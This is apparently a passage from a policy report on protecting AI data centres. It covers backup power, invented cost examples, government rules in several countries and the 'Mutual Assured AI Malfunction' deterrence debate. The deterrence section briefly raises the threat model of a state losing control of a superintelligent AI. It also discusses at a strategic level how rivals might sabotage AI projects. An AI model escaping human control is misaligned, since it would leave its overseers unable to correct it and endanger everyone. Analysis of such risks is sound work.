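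That uses up the $7 million. If the owner found another $3 million, it should go on separate controls. Buying them first would have achieved nothing against this attacker, who was not planning to use the controls. Because an attacker can switch to whichever weakness remains, the savings from blocking attacks can't be added together the way savings from preventing accidents can.

The attack plan prevents 2 fewer hours of accidental outage than the accident plan, but 39 more days of outage if someone attacks. It therefore prevents more downtime on average if the chance of an attack over the five years is above about 0.2%, or one in 470.

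The order depends on what the attacker can do. If an intruder could also wreck equipment through the controls and close the hall for 150 days, the spare would still come first, but separate controls would come second. If the attacker had drones and c was 0.9, separating the paths alone would only cut the expected outage from 45 days to 42. The owner should then buy the spare and put the remaining $4 million towards capacity in another region.

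The value of the idle computers alone would not justify either plan. At the Atlanta site's cost per megawatt, the hall loses about $208,000 of its value a day, so avoiding 3.5 hours of accidental downtime saves about $30,000. The attack plan would pay for itself only if the chance of an attack within five years were about 86%. The case for either plan therefore depends mostly on what the hall's users would lose if it stopped.

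## What do governments require, and should they require more?

No general federal law in the United States requires a private AI data centre to have a backup generator or to keep duplicate power equipment apart. European Union law covers both backup power and deliberate attack, but it mostly requires operators to manage the risk and lets them choose how.

| Place | Main rules for private data centres | Backup power | Deliberate attack |
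|---|---|---|---|
| United States | No sector of their own; grid standards awaiting federal approval | No general duty | No general duty |
| United Kingdom | Critical-infrastructure status since 2024; cyber bill introduced in 2025 | Indirectly, as a risk to the service | Mainly attacks through computer systems |
| European Union | NIS2 directive and its technical rules | Yes, including redundancy and emergency fuel | Yes, both physical and digital |
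| South Korea | Disaster rules adopted after a fire in 2022 | Yes, mainly against fire and breakdown | Mainly hacking, at designated facilities |

### The United States: advice for data centres, rules for utilities

The US government divides critical infrastructure into sectors, such as energy and water, and names a lead agency for each. There were 16 sectors in August 2026 (Johnson, 2026, *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*). Data centres are not one of them, but an AI data centre can fall under several, each with a different lead agency.

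Matt Hayden, a former homeland security official, told Johnson that designation marks an industry as part of something the population and the economy depend on. Designation mostly helps companies, which can get incident response, security software and threat intelligence from the government, often for free. Several of the 16 designated sectors still have mostly voluntary security rules, so adding a seventeenth would not automatically require companies to buy a second generator.

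The government is stricter about its own computing. FedRAMP, the programme that approves cloud services for federal agencies, requires the most sensitive services to have redundancy and follow physical security rules. A 2023 law set minimum requirements for agencies' data centres, but *US communities face uncertainties as federal data center law expires* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported in June that the law was due to lapse with no replacement in sight. Neither measure applies to a company that trains a model for itself. The American Security Project says that no federal rule requires background checks for people with access to AI data centres.

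NIST's draft guidance for AI data centres, on which public comment closed in September 2026, is voluntary, but federal contracts could make it binding. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, points out that federal contracts already require compliance with earlier NIST guidance. An AI company that sells to the government might therefore have to follow the final version without any new law. But the draft leaves out backup power, so a contract clause requiring compliance would not yet cover it.

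The August 2026 order on foreign grid equipment concerns who made a generator or UPS unit, not how many a site should own.

Utilities, by contrast, must follow security standards known as CIP, which NERC writes and enforces. They cover staff training, control networks, recovery plans and suppliers. Federal regulators ordered one of them, CIP-014, after the Metcalf shooting. It deals with physical attacks on substations whose loss could destabilise the wider grid. A substation that feeds one AI campus may not be covered, because the grid could stay stable without it.

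Losing a less important substation can still be serious for the people it serves. In December 2022, gunfire at two substations in Moore County, North Carolina, left about 45,000 people without power for nearly five days. HSToday's *Interdependency*, an article on the shared risks of utilities and data centres, proposes using CIP-014's methods at every critical facility that connects to a data centre. It also suggests that the two industries agree on a design basis threat, which describes the attackers a site should be protected against. The nuclear industry developed this idea, and it would help here because it is hard to judge whether a site is secure without specifying the attacker.

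For now, developers largely decide for themselves which precautions to take. WilmerHale's *Data Center Security* (2026), written for companies that build and run data centres, warns that foreign states are preparing access to American infrastructure and recommends precautions at every stage of a project, but this is legal advice that clients can decline.

### Grid rules for very large loads

American regulators are much closer to imposing duties that protect the grid from data centres. In July 2026 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate electricity transmission, ordered NERC to submit mandatory standards for "computational loads" by the end of the year. The order, *Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration* (2026), came six days before the largest of the Virginia disconnections. NERC had already planned to finish by then, but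 its timetable was voluntary and FERC wanted more certainty, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Directs NERC to Submit Rules Addressing Risks* (2026).

The proposed standards passed their final industry ballot in October. They would apply to computational loads of at least 50 MW that connect to the grid at 100 kilovolts or more (Walton, 2026, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*). The 10 MW hall from the earlier examples and a larger site with a 13.8-kilovolt connection would both be exempt. NERC and PJM sent separate proposals to FERC in November (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*). They were still proposals at the start of December.

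It also matters which companies the rules will bind. An AI company often rents its building from one firm and buys power from another. The July order left NERC to work out which of them must register and comply, according to Snell & Wilmer's *FERC Moves to Bring Data Centers and Other Computational Loads*.

PJM began considering "ride-through" requirements after data centres dropped 3.8 gigawatts of demand in July, according to *PJM eyes data center, crypto reliability requirements* (Howland, 2026). Ride-through means staying connected to the grid during a brief disturbance instead of switching to backup power. This would help with one common cause of trouble, because dozens of sites with similar settings would no longer disconnect in the same second.

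But a ride-through rule governs when a site may leave the grid, and a site with no generators could meet it. The rule might lead a site like Microsoft's near Atlanta to install more batteries, because computers without a UPS may not tolerate a deep voltage dip. Those batteries would need to last only seconds to satisfy the grid operator, so they would not help in an attack that cuts the supply for a week.

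FERC is also changing how large customers get connected. In June, FERC (2026) told all six regional grid operators under its authority to justify or reform their rules. Its aims were faster connections, fair costs and a stable grid. The operators replied on 16 November. PJM proposed to study new power stations and new large customers together in a one-year review, while other operators concentrated on flexible demand, customers who bring their own generation, and clearer costs (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*).

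These rules affect backup power indirectly, because a data centre that is connected sooner by agreeing to leave the grid when electricity is scarce will use up its redundancy more often. In October FERC rejected most of an earlier PJM plan to cut off large customers that had not brought matching new generation, partly because it found that the plan intruded on the states' powers (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*). A federal grid rule on how many generators data centres must own might meet the same objection.

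### Britain, the European Union and South Korea

The British government designated data centres as critical national infrastructure in September 2024. This gave operators a dedicated team of officials and priority access to the National Cyber Security Centre. As with the American sectors, the designation itself did not legally require operators to have backup power.

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which the government introduced in November 2025, goes further. As introduced, it covers data centres of 1 MW or more, or 10 MW or more if a company runs the site only for its own use. It requires operators to manage risks to the computer systems their service relies on and to give notice of serious incidents within 24 hours. The maximum fine is £17 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Ministers could also order a company to act against a particular threat to national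 security.

The bill doesn't require a specific number of generators or hours of fuel. A regulator could still object to weak backup power, because a power failure interrupts the service just as a hack can. The bill applies less clearly to a purely physical attack, such as gunfire at a transformer, because its duties are about computer systems.

The European Union has two relevant directives, both from 2022. The Critical Entities Resilience directive covers physical threats, including sabotage and terrorism. But it exempts digital infrastructure, which includes data centres, from most of its duties because NIS2, the cybersecurity directive, already covers that sector.

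NIS2 requires an "all-hazards" approach, so operators have to protect their systems and the physical surroundings. The European Commission's technical rules of October 2024 are unusually specific about power. Data-centre providers have to protect their sites against power failures, consider redundant utilities, and test the supply. They should have contracts for emergency fuel where appropriate. A separate passage covers "intentional or unintentional" physical threats.

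That is the clearest legal duty in this comparison, although "consider" and "where appropriate" give operators a lot of discretion. An operator could consider a second supply, decide against it, and write down why. The rules don't require operators to assess whether one attack could disable both supplies. NIS2's definition of a data-centre service also excludes sites that a company runs only for its own use, so an AI company that trains models in its own building may not be covered by this part of the law unless it also sells cloud services. The British bill avoids that gap with its 10 MW threshold. Many EU countries were also late to write NIS2 into national law.

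In October 2022, a battery fire at a private data centre in Pangyo, South Korea, disrupted Kakao, the country's dominant messaging service, for days. Within two months, parliament brought large private data centres and online services into the government's disaster planning. But the government did not hold its own computers to the same standard, as the Daejeon fire showed three years later.

The government then promised to overhaul its own infrastructure. That should help ministries, but it places no new duty on AI companies. The disaster rules were written for fires and breakdowns. An older law protects facilities that ministries designate as critical against electronic attacks such as hacking.

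### The case for a seventeenth sector

The American Security Project wants President Trump to add AI data centres to the list of critical sectors, with CISA as the lead agency. It notes that federal agencies have more than 440 "high-impact" uses of AI, where the output is the main basis for decisions with serious effects on people or national security. More than half of agencies are adopting AI agents that act without waiting for a person. If a data centre stops, that work stops too, and no single federal agency is responsible for leading the response.

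*Securing the Stack*, a June 2026 report, proposes limiting the new sector to sites with more than 100 MW of new demand for AI, the threshold in an earlier presidential order on permits. CISA and NIST would write minimum standards that vary with the size of the site and the sensitivity of its work. Operators would have to report cyber incidents. A permanent group of agencies would map how data centres depend on water, power and communications, and run joint exercises.

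The mapping may be the most useful part for backup power. Two companies can each have a sound contract for emergency diesel with the same depot, and only someone who could see both contracts would notice that they share a supplier.

The proposal is weaker on power equipment than its summary suggests. The summary calls for baselines for both cyber and physical security, but the detailed recommendation covers only minimum cybersecurity standards. It does not propose requirements for hours of fuel, separation between power paths or maximum recovery time. CISA's own guide to resilient power would be an obvious starting point for such standards.

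The $2 billion that the project recommends for cyber and physical defences would also buy limited protection. If companies spread it in proportion to their new spending on AI computing, a site as expensive as Microsoft's near Atlanta would get about $96 million. That could pay for spare transformers, better fences and separate control networks, but it is only about a third of the $300 million that full backup for the site cost in the earlier invented example.

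Americans for Responsible Innovation, a non-profit group, proposed a broader sector in August that would include AI models and chips as well as data centres. Terrence Kelly and Jessica Maksimov, who wrote the proposal, argue that so many industries rely on a handful of models that one attack could spread across several sectors. They also chose CISA, which already leads eight sectors, to lead this one. In Johnson's article, Hayden expects AI companies to come under critical-infrastructure rules eventually, but predicts that naming one agency to lead would start a "bureaucratic turf war".

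CISA might not be eager for the job. Its October 2026 strategic plan gives special attention to supply chains but mentions AI only briefly, according to *CISA promises proactive critical infrastructure defense in new strategic plan* (Geller, 2026). The American Security Project accepts that the agency would need more money and staff.

### Too many rules, or too few?

One data centre may hold medical records, bank data and federal systems, each with its own security rules, while the state regulates its electricity service and the city regulates its generators. The American Security Project argues that these overlapping rules slow construction and favour the largest companies, which leaves the country dependent on fewer suppliers. It also proposes new standards, which make sense only if they replace some of the old ones, for example by letting one inspection of the power system satisfy every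 regulator. The proposal calls for a streamlined framework but does not list which rules it would abolish.

Delay is a more serious objection. Suppose a rule adds a month to construction but prevents a six-month outage if an attack comes. Counting only computing time, the rule is worth the delay if the chance of such an attack is at least one in six. A rule that adds a year loses more computing time than it saves, even if an attack is certain. This comparison slightly overstates the harm of delay, because a company whose building is late can postpone buying the computers, while an outage leaves expensive machines idle. Still, it favours rules that builders can meet without waiting for scarce equipment, such as a requirement for separate passwords, which take days to set up. A second large transformer may take more than two years to arrive.

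AI companies may protect their sites too little even if they are rich enough to pay for it, which is the usual reply to complaints about cost. They will pay when their own losses justify it, but an attack can also harm a site's users. In an invented example, an attack has a 5% chance of happening over five years and would cost the owner $100 million and the users $900 million. A measure that prevents the damage costs $20 million. The owner would save an expected $5 million, so a sensible owner declines. The owner and users together would save an expected $50 million, so the measure is well worth buying.

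A government can close that gap with a rule or a subsidy, or customers can demand protection in their contracts and pay for it. Contracts work fairly well for a bank that can compare suppliers, but badly for the millions of people who depend on a service without choosing where it runs.

It is harder to decide who should pay for defence against another state. Companies don't normally buy air defences, and American law bars them from shooting down drones. Nuclear power offers a precedent. Since 1967, US regulations have excused the owners of nuclear plants from designing against attacks by "an enemy of the United States". Owners must protect their plants against a defined group of attackers, and the government is responsible for anything beyond that.

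The same division would suit data centres. Operators would pay for protection against accidents, thieves, dishonest employees and small teams. The government would pay for extra measures at sites it wanted to survive a war, since those sites serve a public purpose. The boundary is less clear for hacking than for missiles, because a state's hackers and a criminal gang may use the same stolen password, which only the owner can change.

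### Would better protection weaken deterrence?

Some strategists also object to hardening AI data centres because they think the world is safer if rival states can sabotage each other's most advanced AI projects. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) makes this argument out of concern about superintelligence, meaning AI that is vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks.

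If one state races to build such a system, its rivals have reason to fear that it might lose control of the AI, which would endanger everyone, or keep control and use the AI to dominate them. Either outcome threatens the rivals' survival, so they would rather disable the project than wait. A government that expects this has little reason to start the race. Hendrycks and colleagues call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

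They describe a ladder of increasingly serious actions, from spying through covert sabotage and open cyberattacks to missile strikes on data centres or their power stations. Power supplies are therefore one of the things a rival would threaten. In their theory, this vulnerability, which people writing about the rest of this subject treat as a defect, helps keep the peace.

Hendrycks and colleagues call attempts to harden huge data centres "extraordinarily prohibitive and unwise". Building one deep underground would take three to five times as long as building on the surface and could bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Insiders and hackers could still get in, and even a rumour of such a project might alarm rivals into acting early. The researchers therefore want states to agree not to fortify data centres, as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed by treaty in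 1972 to limit defences against ballistic missiles.

Whether ordinary protection has the same effect depends on what it stops. Let s be the chance that rivals can halt a project, G the gain to a state if its project succeeds, and L its loss if rivals halt it. Racing looks worthwhile if

(1−s)G > sL,

which is the same as s < G/(G+L). If the gain is four times the loss, rivals deter the race as long as they have more than an 80% chance of stopping it.

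The next table uses invented chances for three methods and assumes that they succeed or fail independently.

| Project | Covert sabotage works | Cyberattack works | Missile strike works | At least one works | Both quieter methods fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lightly protected | 50% | 50% | 95% | 99% | 25% |
| Protected against intruders | 10% | 10% | 95% | 96% | 81% |
| Also protected against missiles | 10% | 10% | 50% | 60% | 81% |

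Protection against intruders barely changes the chance of stopping the project, which stays well above 80%. Only a bunker or something like it (the last row) makes the race attractive. On these numbers, the measures in the previous section are compatible with deterrence.

But the last column shows a danger in the second row, where rivals who want to stop the project will probably have only missiles left. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) makes this criticism of MAIM, arguing that AI projects will probably become much harder to hack and sabotage as AI itself finds and repairs many of their flaws. Deterrence would then rest on the threat of missile strikes, which the paper considers dangerously unstable between nuclear powers.

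A rival might also be unwilling to fire missiles at a nuclear power. Then only the two quieter methods would work as a deterrent, and protection against intruders cuts their combined chance of success from 75% to 19%. Hardening therefore makes deterrence rely more on violence or, if the threat of violence isn't credible, removes most of the deterrent. Hendrycks and colleagues partly answer this by suggesting that a state could threaten other targets, such as its rival's trade or military bases. If that threat is enough, though, hardening data centres does much less harm to deterrence, and the argument against it is weaker.

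#### Can rivals see what they are deterring?

The threat works only if states can tell a dangerous project from an ordinary one. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) calls this arrangement the "Threat of Sabotage" regime and concludes that it would be stable only if each side could see enough of the other's work and had the means to disrupt it.

It is hard to tell from the outside what a data centre is being used for. The same chips can train a model and answer customers' questions on the same day, and Microsoft has designed its newest sites to switch between kinds of work. *Against racing to AGI* describes a scenario in which a state wrongly concludes that its opponent is training the most advanced system yet in a particular building. To keep its threat believable, the state considers firing missiles at the building, risking nuclear war.

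Hendrycks and colleagues recommend inspections, so that states don't have to rely on spying. They also suggest that AI systems could check a site and report only whether it was breaking the rules, an idea they call speculative. They want large data centres built far from cities, so that fewer people would die if deterrence failed. Remote sites may have fewer independent grid connections and longer journeys for fuel trucks and repair crews, which could leave them more exposed to ordinary power failures.

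Deterrence can also fail through misunderstanding. Everyone involved in the decision has to know that the threat exists and believe it, including officials who join a crisis late. *Against racing to AGI* warns, in a phrase from the Cuban missile crisis, that there is always someone who "doesn't get the word". AI is also a less stable subject for deterrence than nuclear weapons, because its capabilities change from month to month.

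#### What if there is no single target?

MAIM depends on large, visible data centres. As training methods improve, a given result needs less computing, and companies can spread the work over more places. *Against racing to AGI* concludes that sabotage could hold back the most advanced projects only temporarily.

In the earlier example of a training run split over four sites, losing one site for six months delayed the model by only 20 days. To cause a six-month delay, a rival would have to disable most of the sites, which would take more attacks in more places and carry a greater chance of killing people. Companies may split training runs across sites simply because it is hard to find enough power in one place, and this would weaken the deterrent even if no one intended it to.

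Hendrycks and colleagues rely on the "relative ease" of sabotage, but the evidence also casts some doubt on how easily a state could carry out the quieter attacks. *Against racing to AGI* replies that even states with strong hacking units have caused few very damaging cyberattacks during real wars. Ukraine's 2015 blackout fits that pattern, since months of preparation produced an outage of about six hours. The drone strikes in the Gulf and Russia did far more damage, but they were the kind of open attack that MAIM is supposed to make unnecessary.

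### Criminals, accidents and states

Hendrycks and colleagues want strong security to keep advanced models away from terrorists and small hostile states, which they treat separately because threats may not deter them. But they object to fortifying a project so heavily that rival great powers could no longer stop it.

Most of the duties a government might sensibly impose fall well short of that. Tests under full load and tested fuel deliveries mainly protect against accidents. Background checks and separate passwords keep out criminals and make an attack by a state harder, but not impossible. A requirement to report attacks on power equipment would probably help deterrence, because governments could then tell sabotage from breakdowns and would be less likely to blame the wrong country.

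States also attack data centres for reasons unrelated to superintelligence, as Iran and Ukraine did in 2026. Leaving sites weak in the hope of preventing an AI race would expose hospitals and businesses to such attacks. It would also achieve nothing if a rival state fortified its own sites, and no agreement forbids that.

Defences against small attackers can also protect against great powers, as the history of the missile-defence treaty shows. The treaty allowed each side a small defence. The United States withdrew in 2002, arguing that it needed better protection against terrorists and hostile smaller states, while Russia objected that the same defences might one day work against its own missiles. Spare transformers raise a milder version of this problem. A site that can replace its main transformer in three weeks recovers quickly from a storm or a gunman, but also from a rival's attempt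 to stop a dangerous project.

That drawback seems acceptable for an ordinary data centre, because a determined rival can strike again and users benefit from faster repair after any failure. For the few sites that might train the most powerful systems, the government would have to weigh the risk to the site against the fear that a nearly invulnerable one would cause abroad. A cybersecurity agency or grid regulator can write good rules for fuel, testing and separate controls, but it lacks the information and authority to make that judgement.
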